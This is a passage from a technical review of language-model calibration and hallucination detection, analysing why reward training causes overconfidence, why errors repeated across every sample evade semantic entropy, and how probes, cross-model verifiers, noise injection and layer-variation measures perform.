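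*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical licensing questions. Answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

### Why rewarding one good answer raises confidence

Suppose that on a certain kind of question, a model's first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice is right the other 40%. Let q be the probability it gives to its first choice. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative log-probability of the right answer, so its average loss is

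−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q is 0.6. Now suppose reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is largest when q is 1.

| q | Average loss | Average reward | Chance that 15 samples all give the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.05% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 21% |
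| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.598 | 86% |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.60 | 100% |

The model earns the most reward by giving its first choice every time, even though that choice is wrong on 40% of the questions. Developers often limit how far this training can move a model from its starting point, so q, the probability of giving the first choice, may never reach 1. But even if q were 0.99, most of the errors on these questions would be repeated in all 15 samples drawn by a detector.

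*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) makes the same criticism of right-or-wrong rewards and proposes also rewarding the model for accurately estimating the probability that its answer is correct. Benchmarks also encourage guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

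Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why base models should be calibrated. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its answers to some questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering the probability of its top answer on those questions would reduce its pretraining loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume, with only partial proof, that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will be distributed. The argument doesn't apply to training that maximises a reward.

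Calibration differed among three versions of one Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The base version and a version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. Because all three versions started from the same model, this is good evidence that the type of post-training affects calibration, though it comes from only one base model.

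### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models since 2025

Nakkiran and colleagues' main experiment covered models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Calibration wasn't related to accuracy, so the experiment did not reproduce the benefit of size that Kadavath and colleagues found. Perhaps the lettered format holds small models back, rather than poor estimates of their own accuracy. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

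Writing out their reasoning made base models underconfident on school mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but too many samples gave a different one.

Müller and colleagues tested up to 20 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from five providers. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, many instruction-tuned models (those post-trained to follow instructions), though not Mistral's, gave nearly all the probability to one letter almost every time, which the researchers call polarisation. Among models trained to reason before answering, gpt-oss and Magistral also gave extreme probabilities, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were about as well calibrated as their base models or better. The reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options, while the reasoning from gpt-oss and Magistral narrowed to one early. Differences in training probably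 explain this, but the providers haven't disclosed enough to test it.

Müller and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that a polarised model's scores can no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. They judged the scores by calibration, not AUROC, and a right answer with a probability of 0.9999 can still rank above a wrong one with 0.999. Plaut and colleagues found that the MSP of most chat models ranked answers better than chance.

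The two studies also seem to disagree about whether agreement between samples is a well-calibrated measure of confidence. Müller and colleagues found that it was in post-trained models, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues often found it overconfident. Differences between their tasks may explain much of the disagreement. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately, so consistently rejecting an obviously wrong option counted as a confident correct judgement. Their summary measure, the correlation between confidence and accuracy, was also lenient, because it can be perfect even if confidence is always 20 points too high.

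Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the usual way to train reasoning models, can worsen calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), every model tested on mathematics had an ECE above 0.3 before this training, mostly from overconfidence, and the training made the overconfidence worse. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also found that calibration deteriorated under GRPO, a common algorithm for such training. Its modified algorithm improved both accuracy and calibration in two mathematics models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

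When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a high probability for the final answer mostly shows that the answer agrees with that reasoning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) tested this by replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning that supported the opposite label. The model switched its answer to that label, still with a probability extremely close to 1.

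Models can also be overconfident when asked to check their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies this self-assessment as a basic cause of miscalibration in instruction-tuned models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that such models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user.

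These calibration results don't measure how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, 2025) compared 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on a difficult multiple-choice test. Size, post-training and reasoning ability all affected the quality of the confidence scores, but well-calibrated scores did not necessarily rank answers well.

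### Counting the errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how many errors sampling can't reveal. They took each model's greedy answer to a question and drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise. They compared meanings using the same rule as semantic entropy.

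The study covered nine instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions). Another language model marked the answers, and a manual check of 300 marks found only one disagreement. The table gives the counts for TriviaQA, and the last column gives shares calculated from them.

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
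|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models grow, while self-consistent errors stay level or increase. This slightly oversimplifies the TriviaQA results, in which self-consistent errors rose sharply between the smallest models and those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then levelled off or fell. From Llama's 8B model to its 70B model, they fell by a fifth, while inconsistent errors fell by more than half. The share of errors that were self-consistent rose with every increase in model size in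 both families.

Withholding every answer on which Llama-3.1-70B's samples disagreed would catch about two-thirds of its errors. The other 3,819 would remain, and drawing more samples would remove few of them, because the counts changed little after about ten samples.

The counts of self-consistent errors depend on the sampling temperature. Suppose a wrong one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples would repeat the error 21% of the time. At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.988, and all 15 would repeat it 83% of the time. A higher temperature would therefore have produced fewer self-consistent errors. The strict definition lowers the counts, since an error that appears in 14 of the 15 samples is classed as inconsistent.

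All nine models were post-trained, so the study doesn't show how many of these errors come from post-training and how many from pretraining. Tan and colleagues traced a few examples to likely causes. One model kept naming aluminium instead of magnesium as the lightest widely used structural metal, a mistake found on many websites. Another confused a full moon with a new moon.

### How well detectors find repeated errors

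To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues made two test sets for each model and dataset. Both contained right answers, with self-consistent errors in one set and the same number of inconsistent errors in the other. The table gives AUROCs in percent. The last two columns are averages of the published results for four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on both datasets.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, inconsistent | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, self-consistent | All eight tests, inconsistent | All eight tests, self-consistent |
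|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 82 | 63 | 75 | 56 |
| Self-evaluation, P(True) | 76 | 63 | 79 | 66 |
| Semantic entropy | 88 | 46 | 88 | 46 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 92 | 79 | 91 | 81 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 91 | 73 | 89 | 75 |

Semantic entropy's poor performance on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from its definition. When all the samples agree, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible score. A self-consistent error therefore scores the same as a right answer or lower, so AUROC can't exceed 50. If 92% of right answers also had zero entropy and the rest had more, AUROC would be 46. In two of the eight tests AUROC slightly exceeded 50, probably because a new set of samples occasionally contained some disagreement.

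Defining these errors as ones repeated in every sample doesn't guarantee that the other detectors will do worse on them. Such errors tend to have high probabilities, so token probability was likely to be somewhat worse at detecting them. But correct answers could still have higher probabilities, and with Llama-3.1-8B they often did. With the two Qwen models, token probability performed close to chance.

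The drop is more informative for probes, because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't involve hidden states. These errors apparently resemble correct answers in the model's hidden states as well as in its output. The probes still found many of them, but Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, and a single probe that had to detect both kinds might do worse.

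### What the mix of errors does to AUROC

A benchmark normally reports one AUROC for all errors together. If a share s of the errors are self-consistent, and the right answers are the same in both comparisons, then

overall AUROC = s × (AUROC on self-consistent errors) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on inconsistent errors)

This holds because AUROC averages over pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and a randomly chosen wrong answer is self-consistent with probability s. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ give the following.

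| Self-consistent share of errors | Semantic entropy | Token probability | Probe, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 78 | 90 |
| 50% | 67 | 73 | 86 |
| 80% | 55 | 67 | 82 |

Semantic entropy no longer outperforms token probability once self-consistent errors exceed about 27% of the total. The figures for the probe are rough because they combine results from two separately trained probes.

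A share of 20% is realistic for these models, but 50% and 80% are well above any share in the TriviaQA counts. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, where the share was 21%, the formula predicts an overall AUROC of 84 for semantic entropy and 80 for token probability. With no example questions in the prompt, Janiak and colleagues measured 83.2 and 78.9 for the same model and dataset. The match is close, although they sampled differently and counted refusals as errors.

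The formula also shows how a detector could get worse as models improve. If semantic entropy detected each kind of error just as well in Llama-3.1-70B, its overall AUROC on TriviaQA would still drop from 84 to 79, only because the share of self-consistent errors rises to 32%. That would fit OpenHalDet's finding that sampling-based detectors didn't improve with the 70B model. However, Tan and colleagues didn't test detectors on answers from models that large.

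### Using a second model's hidden states

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to have another model, the verifier, process the question and the answer. They train a second probe on the verifier's hidden states and combine the two probes' scores:

score = (1 − λ) × (score from the original model) + λ × (score from the verifier)

The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and was chosen on separate validation questions. The verifier needs only one forward pass, whereas comparing samples from both models would require many more generations.

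With Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier, the AUROC on SciQ rose from 79 to 87 for Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors and from 92 to 94 for its inconsistent errors. Across all eight tests, the combination raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 81 to 86 when the probes were trained on the same dataset, and from 75 to 83 when trained on the other one.

The idea came from observing that different models rarely make the same errors. Five other models shared between 5.4% and 28.7% of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, depending on the model and the dataset. The next table lists this overlap and the AUROC for self-consistent errors with each verifier, all in percent.

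| Verifier for Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC, SciQ | AUROC, TriviaQA | Shared errors, SciQ | Shared errors, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 86.6 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6 | 87.1 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.5 | 88.3 | 20.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.9 | 93.8 | 22.4 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 87.9 | 95.1 | 15.9 | 5.4 |

Low overlap in errors doesn't fully explain the gains. On SciQ, Qwen2.5-3B shared the fewest errors with the original model but helped least. Small models make few self-consistent errors, so they have little chance to share them. The verifier's size made more difference, and larger verifiers also worked best with a higher λ. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the larger model having learned more facts. An operator with access to a 70-billion-parameter model could also use it to answer the question directly.

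That makes the method less promising for the strongest models, which have no larger model to check them. The two 3B verifiers improved detection for a 7B model, but only by half a point to two points. Models from different developers may also be most likely to share errors based on popular misconceptions.

### What is unknown about frontier models

Tan and colleagues tested only models with public weights, none larger than 72 billion parameters. Their results don't show what share of the errors made by today's strongest models are self-consistent, especially when those models reason at length before answering. Outsiders could count such errors using only sampled answers and an answer key. But they can't test whether token probabilities distinguish repeated errors from right answers if the provider hides those probabilities, and they can't train a probe without access to the hidden states.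 The verifier's half of the cross-model probe needs only text, so it could be used on a closed model, though the verifier would probably be weaker than the model it checks.

Public figures on frontier models' hallucinations usually measure something other than errors repeated in every sample. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalises wrong guesses (Artificial Analysis (2025)). Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, though the test may have changed since then.

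These rates measure how often a model abstains when it doesn't answer correctly, not how well a detector could find its errors. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, it gives 236 wrong answers and abstains 164 times. A detector has to separate the 236 wrong answers from the 600 right ones, and its AUROC could be high or low. A lower rate could even make errors harder to detect. If a model abstained whenever its samples disagreed, its rate would fall, but every remaining error would be repeated in every sample, so semantic entropy could not find it.

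## Internal instability and what output scores can see of it

When a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, its output shows little or no sign of the error. One explanation is that the internal computation behind the error is unstable in a way that output-confidence scores can't detect. Testing this explanation requires defining instability, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

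### Three meanings of instability

Instability can mean that a small disturbance moves the model's hidden states a long way. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, measures this sensitivity by adding random noise ε to the input embeddings and comparing the final token's hidden state at layer ℓ with and without the noise:

S_ℓ(ε) = ‖h_ℓ(noisy) − h_ℓ(clean)‖ / ‖ε‖

If noise of length 0.5 moves the hidden state by a distance of 8, the sensitivity is 16.

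It can also mean that a token's hidden state varies widely from layer to layer, without any disturbance. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, measure this variation in two ways. Generalised variance is Σ log λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the token's hidden states across all layers, with a small constant added to keep them positive. It grows as the states fill more space. Circular variance considers only direction:

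c = 1 − ‖average over layers of h_ℓ / ‖h_ℓ‖‖

With two layers, c is 0 if the hidden states point the same way, 0.29 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

The third meaning is an abrupt change from one generated token to the next. The obvious measure is the distance between successive hidden states. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, instead compare successive next-token distributions p_t and p_{t−1}, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

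D_t = ½ Σ p_t log(p_t / m) + ½ Σ p_{t−1} log(p_{t−1} / m), where m = (p_t + p_{t−1}) / 2

D_t is 0 if the distributions are identical and log 2, or about 0.69, if no token has a positive probability in both.

A model can be unstable in one of these ways and stable in the others. For example, each layer may change a token's hidden state a lot while small disturbances to that state die out. Evidence that layer-to-layer variation predicts errors therefore doesn't show that sensitivity to small disturbances also predicts them.

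### The argument against output scores

The argument has four steps:

1. MSP and sampling both depend only on the model's output distribution. MSP reads the probabilities directly, and sampling estimates them from repeated draws.
2. Different internal computations can produce the same output distribution.
3. Instability that leaves the output distribution unchanged is therefore invisible to both methods.
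4. Such instability predicts error.

The first step is correct for a fixed model and prompt, because drawing more samples only improves the estimate of the same distribution. This step doesn't apply to ODIN, which also runs the model on an altered input.

The second step is also correct, but it allows fewer hidden differences than it might seem to. A final hidden state has thousands of numbers and a vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens, so two different final states will usually produce at least slightly different probabilities. More differences can be hidden in the earlier layers, where different computations can lead to the same final state. Two models or prompts can also give the same probabilities but respond differently to a small disturbance.

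The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth is an empirical question. To support it, researchers must show that instability predicts errors among answers with similar probabilities and similar variation between samples. Showing that unstable answers are often wrong is not enough, because those answers may also have low probabilities or vary between samples.

### Two answers with the same margin

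Suppose a model answers two questions, each with two options. In both cases, the chosen option's logit is 4 higher than the other's, but a disturbance to an early layer can change this margin more for one question than for the other.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 4 | 4 |
| MSP | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Chance that 15 samples all give the top answer | 76% | 76% |
| Largest change in margin from a perturbation of length 1 | 1 | 10 |
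| Lowest margin after a perturbation of length 0.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Probability of the original answer at that margin | 0.97 | 0.27 |

A perturbation of length 0.5 can flip only the answer to question B, and neither MSP nor sampling can reveal this. But the example doesn't imply that the answer to B is more likely to be wrong.

The figure of 10 applies to the most damaging direction. In a layer with 4,096 numbers, a random perturbation typically changes the margin by about 1/64 of the maximum, so a random perturbation of length 0.5 would move B's margin by only about 0.08. An experiment with random noise needs a much larger perturbation to flip the answer, and may miss a weakness in a particular direction.

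fDBD's distance to a decision boundary, where another token would take over, is the logit gap divided by the distance between the two tokens' output vectors. These vectors are fixed weights, so for the same two tokens, the same gap always gives the same distance. Questions A and B can differ as they do only if they involve different tokens or the disturbance starts before the final state. Liu and colleagues found that hidden states from wrong answers on the CSQA questions were closer to these boundaries on average. But a smaller logit gap would also bring them closer, and the output probabilities already reflect the gap.

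### ODIN treats sensitivity as a good sign

ODIN partly measures sensitivity, because its push raises the score more when the gradient is larger.

But ODIN treats a large increase as evidence that the input is familiar. If the perturbations in the example had length 0.5 and pointed in the most favourable direction, the margins would rise to 4.5 for A and 9 for B, giving probabilities of 0.989 and 0.9999. B would therefore look safer than A, even though it is easier to flip.

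Liang and colleagues justified this choice by the larger gradients they had found for familiar images. They noted that earlier research on adversarial attacks had similarly found that small changes to familiar images often altered the scores significantly. If sensitivity were a sign of hallucination in text, a detector would have to subtract the gradient term instead of adding it.

Other research on images has found that unfamiliar images lie closer to decision boundaries and are less robust to perturbations, which seems to conflict with this finding. Both findings can be true on average, because the distance to a boundary depends on the logit gap as well as the sensitivity. Suppose a familiar image has a gap of 12 and a sensitivity of 4, and an unfamiliar one has a gap of 3 and a sensitivity of 2. Dividing gap by sensitivity gives distances of 3 and 1.5, so the familiar image is more sensitive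 but harder to flip. The findings still conflict for images with equal gaps, where greater sensitivity means a shorter distance.

Images and generated text may also differ because the detectors have different targets. A photograph of a dog contains features the classifier has learned to use, so small changes to them may greatly affect the score, while an image of random noise may contain few such features. When asked about an obscure television series, a language model may be choosing between several partly learned names. Its sensitivity could then reflect competition between the names rather than how familiar the question is. This explanation is plausible but needs a direct test.

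ODIN changes the input to raise the score of the class the model already predicts, whereas experiments on text usually add random noise and observe what changes. In generated text, changing one token early in a calculation can also change everything after it.

### Noise inside the model

The best evidence that sensitivity predicts errors comes from Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*. For each answer, they drew a vector of random numbers between 0 and a small limit. In roughly the top third of the model's layers, they added this vector to the activations of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. They used the same vector for every token in an answer, so each answer in effect came from a slightly different model.

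They reasoned that ordinary sampling mainly shows how one model spreads its probability, and that adding noise should also show how much the answer depends on the exact parameters training happened to produce.

Liu and colleagues began with Llama-2-7B on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. They used greedy decoding, so only the noise could change the answer. Ten answers to the same question varied more when the most common answer was wrong. The entropy of these answers correlated at 0.58 with the entropy from ordinary sampling, which they took as a sign that noise and sampling provide partly different information. But entropy estimated from ten answers is imprecise, so even two repeats of ordinary sampling wouldn't correlate perfectly, and the study doesn't report how closely they would.

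The main experiment combined the noise with sampling at a temperature of 0.5 and used the entropy of ten answers as the score. The table gives AUROCs in percent, without and with noise.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51.4 to 57.1 | 59.0 to 61.7 | 68.7 to 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.5 to 82.7 | 70.7 to 72.8 | 77.4 to 78.5 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 65.9 to 72.5 | 75.1 to 76.6 | 82.0 to 82.0 |
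| Mistral-7B | 75.9 to 78.5 | 76.5 to 79.6 | 75.9 to 77.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 71.6 to 76.1 | 70.6 to 71.6 | 74.0 to 75.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.2 to 79.3 | 67.6 to 69.1 | 73.4 to 75.1 |

The average gain was 4.6 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on CSQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Gains were larger on tasks with written reasoning, where small disturbances can accumulate over more steps. Adding noise also improved other scores on TriviaQA, raising SelfCheckGPT's inference version from 75.8 to 77.5 and semantic entropy from 75.7 to 77.2.

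Liu and colleagues chose the amount of noise separately for each model and dataset, using validation questions with known answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, they also tried one setting, scaled to the size of the model's activations, on all three datasets. The gain on GSM8K then fell from 6.2 points to 3.4.

The choice of layers seemed to matter little. On CSQA with Llama-2-7B, AUROC was 67.6 without noise, 70.0 with noise in the lowest layers, 69.7 in the middle layers and 69.1 in the top layers. But this comparison is weak evidence, because AUROC without noise was 70.6 for the same model and dataset in the main experiment. The two baselines differ by 3.0 points, which is more than noise raised AUROC in any of the layer groups.

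A user without access to the model's internals could get some of the benefit of adding noise by changing the prompt instead. With Llama-3.2-3B, shuffling the worked examples raised AUROC from 70.7 to 72.1 on CSQA and from 77.4 to 78.3 on TriviaQA, slightly less than noise did. On GSM8K, shuffling didn't help, while noise added 6.2 points.

These results support the claim that sensitivity predicts error and that ordinary sampling misses part of the signal. They don't establish the argument's fourth step, because Liu and colleagues tested all errors together. The noise may have mainly improved the ranking of answers that already varied between samples. A direct test would apply the noise to cases where every ordinary sample gives the same wrong answer.

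### The spread of hidden states across samples

A detector can use hidden states and still depend on the samples being different. EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues proposed in *INSIDE*, draws ten answers to a question and takes the hidden state of each answer's last token from a middle layer. It builds a ten-by-ten matrix of the covariances between these hidden states, with a small constant added to the diagonal, and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues:

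EigenScore = (1/K) Σ log λᵢ

where K is the number of answers. If the answers have similar meanings, their hidden states are close together and most eigenvalues are near zero, so the score is low. If the answers differ in meaning, more eigenvalues are large and the score rises.

This measures spread between answers, not any of the three kinds of instability within a single answer. It improves on comparing words because two phrasings of the same answer may have similar hidden states. But if the model writes exactly the same answer ten times, the ten hidden states are also the same, and nine of the ten eigenvalues take their minimum value whether the answer is right or wrong.

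The table gives AUROCs in percent for LLaMA-7B. Lexical similarity is the average word overlap between samples.

| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 64.1 | 57.5 | 74.0 | 83.6 |
| Lexical similarity | 74.8 | 74.9 | 73.8 | 82.6 |
| EigenScore | 80.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 82.7 |

EigenScore did clearly better where answers were longer, but no better than perplexity on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words. In the noise-injection study, EigenScore's AUROC on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B was 77.7 without noise, compared with 75.7 for semantic entropy and 79.3 for length-normalised entropy.

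Chen and colleagues also tried to address errors that the model repeats in every sample. They noticed that the layer before the output often contained extreme activations, and suspected that these made the model overconfident. So while the model generated the samples, they limited each activation to the range between the top and bottom 0.2% of its recent values. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by about one point on CoQA and by less on Natural Questions. They didn't report results for repeated errors separately, so the gain may have come from other errors.

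### Variation across layers

Srey and colleagues trained a detector called SIVR on the variation between layers. For each generated token, it computes the generalised variance, the circular variance and the entropy of the next-token distribution. A small transformer takes these three numbers for each token in order, along with a compressed version of the hidden states, and predicts whether the answer is wrong.

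In one example, a model writes that Praia is a city in Portugal, when it is the capital of Cape Verde. The generalised variance starts high, settles, and then jumps at the word "Portugal". An average over the whole sentence would hide the jump.

They tested SIVR on twelve datasets of questions and factual statements. With Ministral-8B, its average AUROC was 78.1, compared with 65.1 for the probability of the whole answer and 66.0 for average token entropy. These figures don't isolate the value of layer variation, because SIVR trained on labelled answers and the two output scores used no labels. The versions of SIVR with some inputs removed are more informative:

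| Inputs to the trained detector | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Both measures of layer variation | 71.3 |
| Both measures of layer variation, plus token entropy | 76.3 |
| Full hidden states | 75.5 |
| Compressed hidden states | 74.7 |
| Layer variation, token entropy and compressed hidden states (SIVR) | 78.1 |

Layer variation clearly contains some information about errors. Adding token entropy, an output score, improved the result by five points, so the two layer measures weren't a substitute for output confidence. The table doesn't include a detector trained on token entropy alone, so we can't tell how much layer variation adds to token entropy.

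Answer length could also have helped detection. Srey and colleagues labelled answers on datasets such as TriviaQA and SciQ using ROUGE-L, which penalises long answers. A detector that takes the whole token sequence as input could learn to predict these labels partly from length.

SIVR's classifier can learn any relationship between the three numbers and error, including one where more variation means a lower chance of error. Scores that assume a fixed relationship have done poorly. One version of Chain-of-Embeddings, an earlier untrained method based on the size and angle of the changes between successive layers, had an AUROC of 65 on SciQ with Llama-3.2-3B but 32 with Llama-3.1-8B. The same pattern was therefore associated with right answers in one model and wrong answers in the other.

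A detector using only the three numbers transferred to new datasets better than one using hidden states, with an average AUROC of 60.6 compared with 49.4. Srey and colleagues think this is because layer variation is less specific to a task than hidden states are. But one of the three numbers was token entropy, which may explain some of the difference.

### Sudden changes during reasoning

Chen, Cheng and colleagues looked for moments when a model loses track of its reasoning. At each step, they added the divergence D_t to the entropy H_t of the next-token distribution. An answer's instability score is the highest value of this sum:

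S = maxₜ (D_t + H_t)

Chen, Cheng and colleagues calculated both terms from the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens, without using hidden states. They describe the score as a sign of changes in the model's internal state, but it is an output-confidence score by this reference's definition. If it works, it counts against the claim that output scores can't detect instability.

The table gives AUROCs in percent for predicting wrong answers to 1,319 GSM8K problems and 7,405 HotpotQA questions.

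| Model | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.3 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.7 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.4 | 65.4 |

The combined score beat guessing in every case, but nearly all of its value seems to come from entropy. On 300 GSM8K problems with Llama-3.2-1B, the highest entropy alone had an AUROC of 65.0, the highest divergence alone had 51.1, and the combined score had 65.7. The 95% confidence interval for the combined score ran from 55 to 76, so the 0.7-point gain over entropy alone is negligible.

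Chen, Cheng and colleagues suggest that divergence failed because successive lists of top tokens overlapped too little. The full distributions would have much the same problem. After "New", a model may be almost certain that the next token is "York", and after "York", almost certain that it is a comma. D_t is then close to its maximum even though nothing has gone wrong. Most answers will contain at least one such step, so their highest divergences are nearly equal.

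The timing of the peak was more promising. In a separate run of 100 answers from Llama-3.2-1B, 46% were right when the score peaked in the first quarter of the answer, compared with 14% (two of 14) when it peaked in the second half. The researchers propose that a model has time to recover from early instability but not from late instability. However, the sample of late peaks is small.

To connect the score with hidden states, they prove that

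D_t ≥ (κ²σ² / 8) ‖h_t − h_{t−1}‖²

where σ and κ describe how strongly the output matrix and softmax pass on a change in the hidden state. The inequality means that a large change in the hidden state must appear in the output. It doesn't mean that a large change in the output requires a large change in the hidden state. With useful values of κ and σ, it would weaken the case against output scores, at least for changes between steps in the final layer. But κ can't exceed the second-smallest probability in the vocabulary, which is below one in 100,000 for a model with 128,000 tokens. The guaranteed change in the output is therefore practically zero. The researchers acknowledge that the constants can become very small and use the result only as intuition.

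Some wrong answers had low instability throughout. Chen, Cheng and colleagues call them stable but wrong, and suggest that they come from missing knowledge or misleading shortcuts. They blame such errors for a reversed result on ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, where right answers nearly always had higher instability scores than wrong ones (AUROC 5.4). But the model was marked right on only eight of 300 questions (2.7%), far fewer than random guessing should produce. The scoring rule probably rejected many correct answers because of their format, so the reversal is weak evidence about reasoning.

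### Confident errors that are no more sensitive

Okutomi tested whether many confident errors are stable. A system can be stable and still wrong. Suppose each step halves the current value and adds 1. Every starting value settles at 2, and a disturbance of 1 shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25. If the right answer corresponds to a negative value, the system always settles on a wrong answer.

The study used 532 yes-or-no factual items from 11 subject areas. GPT-4.1-mini answered them and stated its confidence. It was right on 64% of the items, and on 21% it was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.8.

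Okutomi then chose 80 items that GPT-4.1-mini had answered with high confidence, 40 correctly and 40 wrongly. Three open-weight models processed each item 40 times with small random changes to the input embeddings. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final layer.

| Model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.82 | 17.11 | 0.30 (−0.65 to 1.28) |
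| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.98 | 15.26 | 0.29 (−0.70 to 1.22) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.51 | 4.51 | 0.00 (−0.32 to 0.32) |

None of the models showed a clear difference in sensitivity between the right and wrong groups. Tests on two of the models with other amounts of noise and with reworded items gave similar results. The wording of the prompt mattered far more, since telling Llama to check for missing evidence reduced its average sensitivity from 16.97 to 10.15.

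The study's main weakness is that it grouped items by GPT-4.1-mini's answers but measured sensitivity in other models. Llama may get an item right that GPT-4.1-mini got wrong. If Llama were wrong on 60% of the items in one group and 20% in the other, the difference in sensitivity between the groups would be only 40% as large as the difference between Llama's own wrong and right answers. Okutomi acknowledges that the test doesn't isolate each model's own confident errors.

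The samples were also too small to rule out a useful signal. For Llama, the measured difference is about 0.13 standard deviations. If both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, that difference would give an AUROC of about 54, and the upper end of the interval would give about 65, similar to the AUROCs of many of the output scores above.

Okutomi's result doesn't contradict the noise-injection study, because Liu and colleagues recorded whether noise changed the answer, while Okutomi recorded how far the hidden state moved. That distance doesn't determine whether the answer changes, since a small movement can cross a decision boundary and a large one may not.

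Okutomi's design is closer to what the argument's fourth step requires, because it compares right and wrong answers that both had high stated confidence. A stronger version would match each model's right and wrong answers on token probability and agreement between samples, and then measure how easily noise changes them.

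## How much hidden states add to output scores

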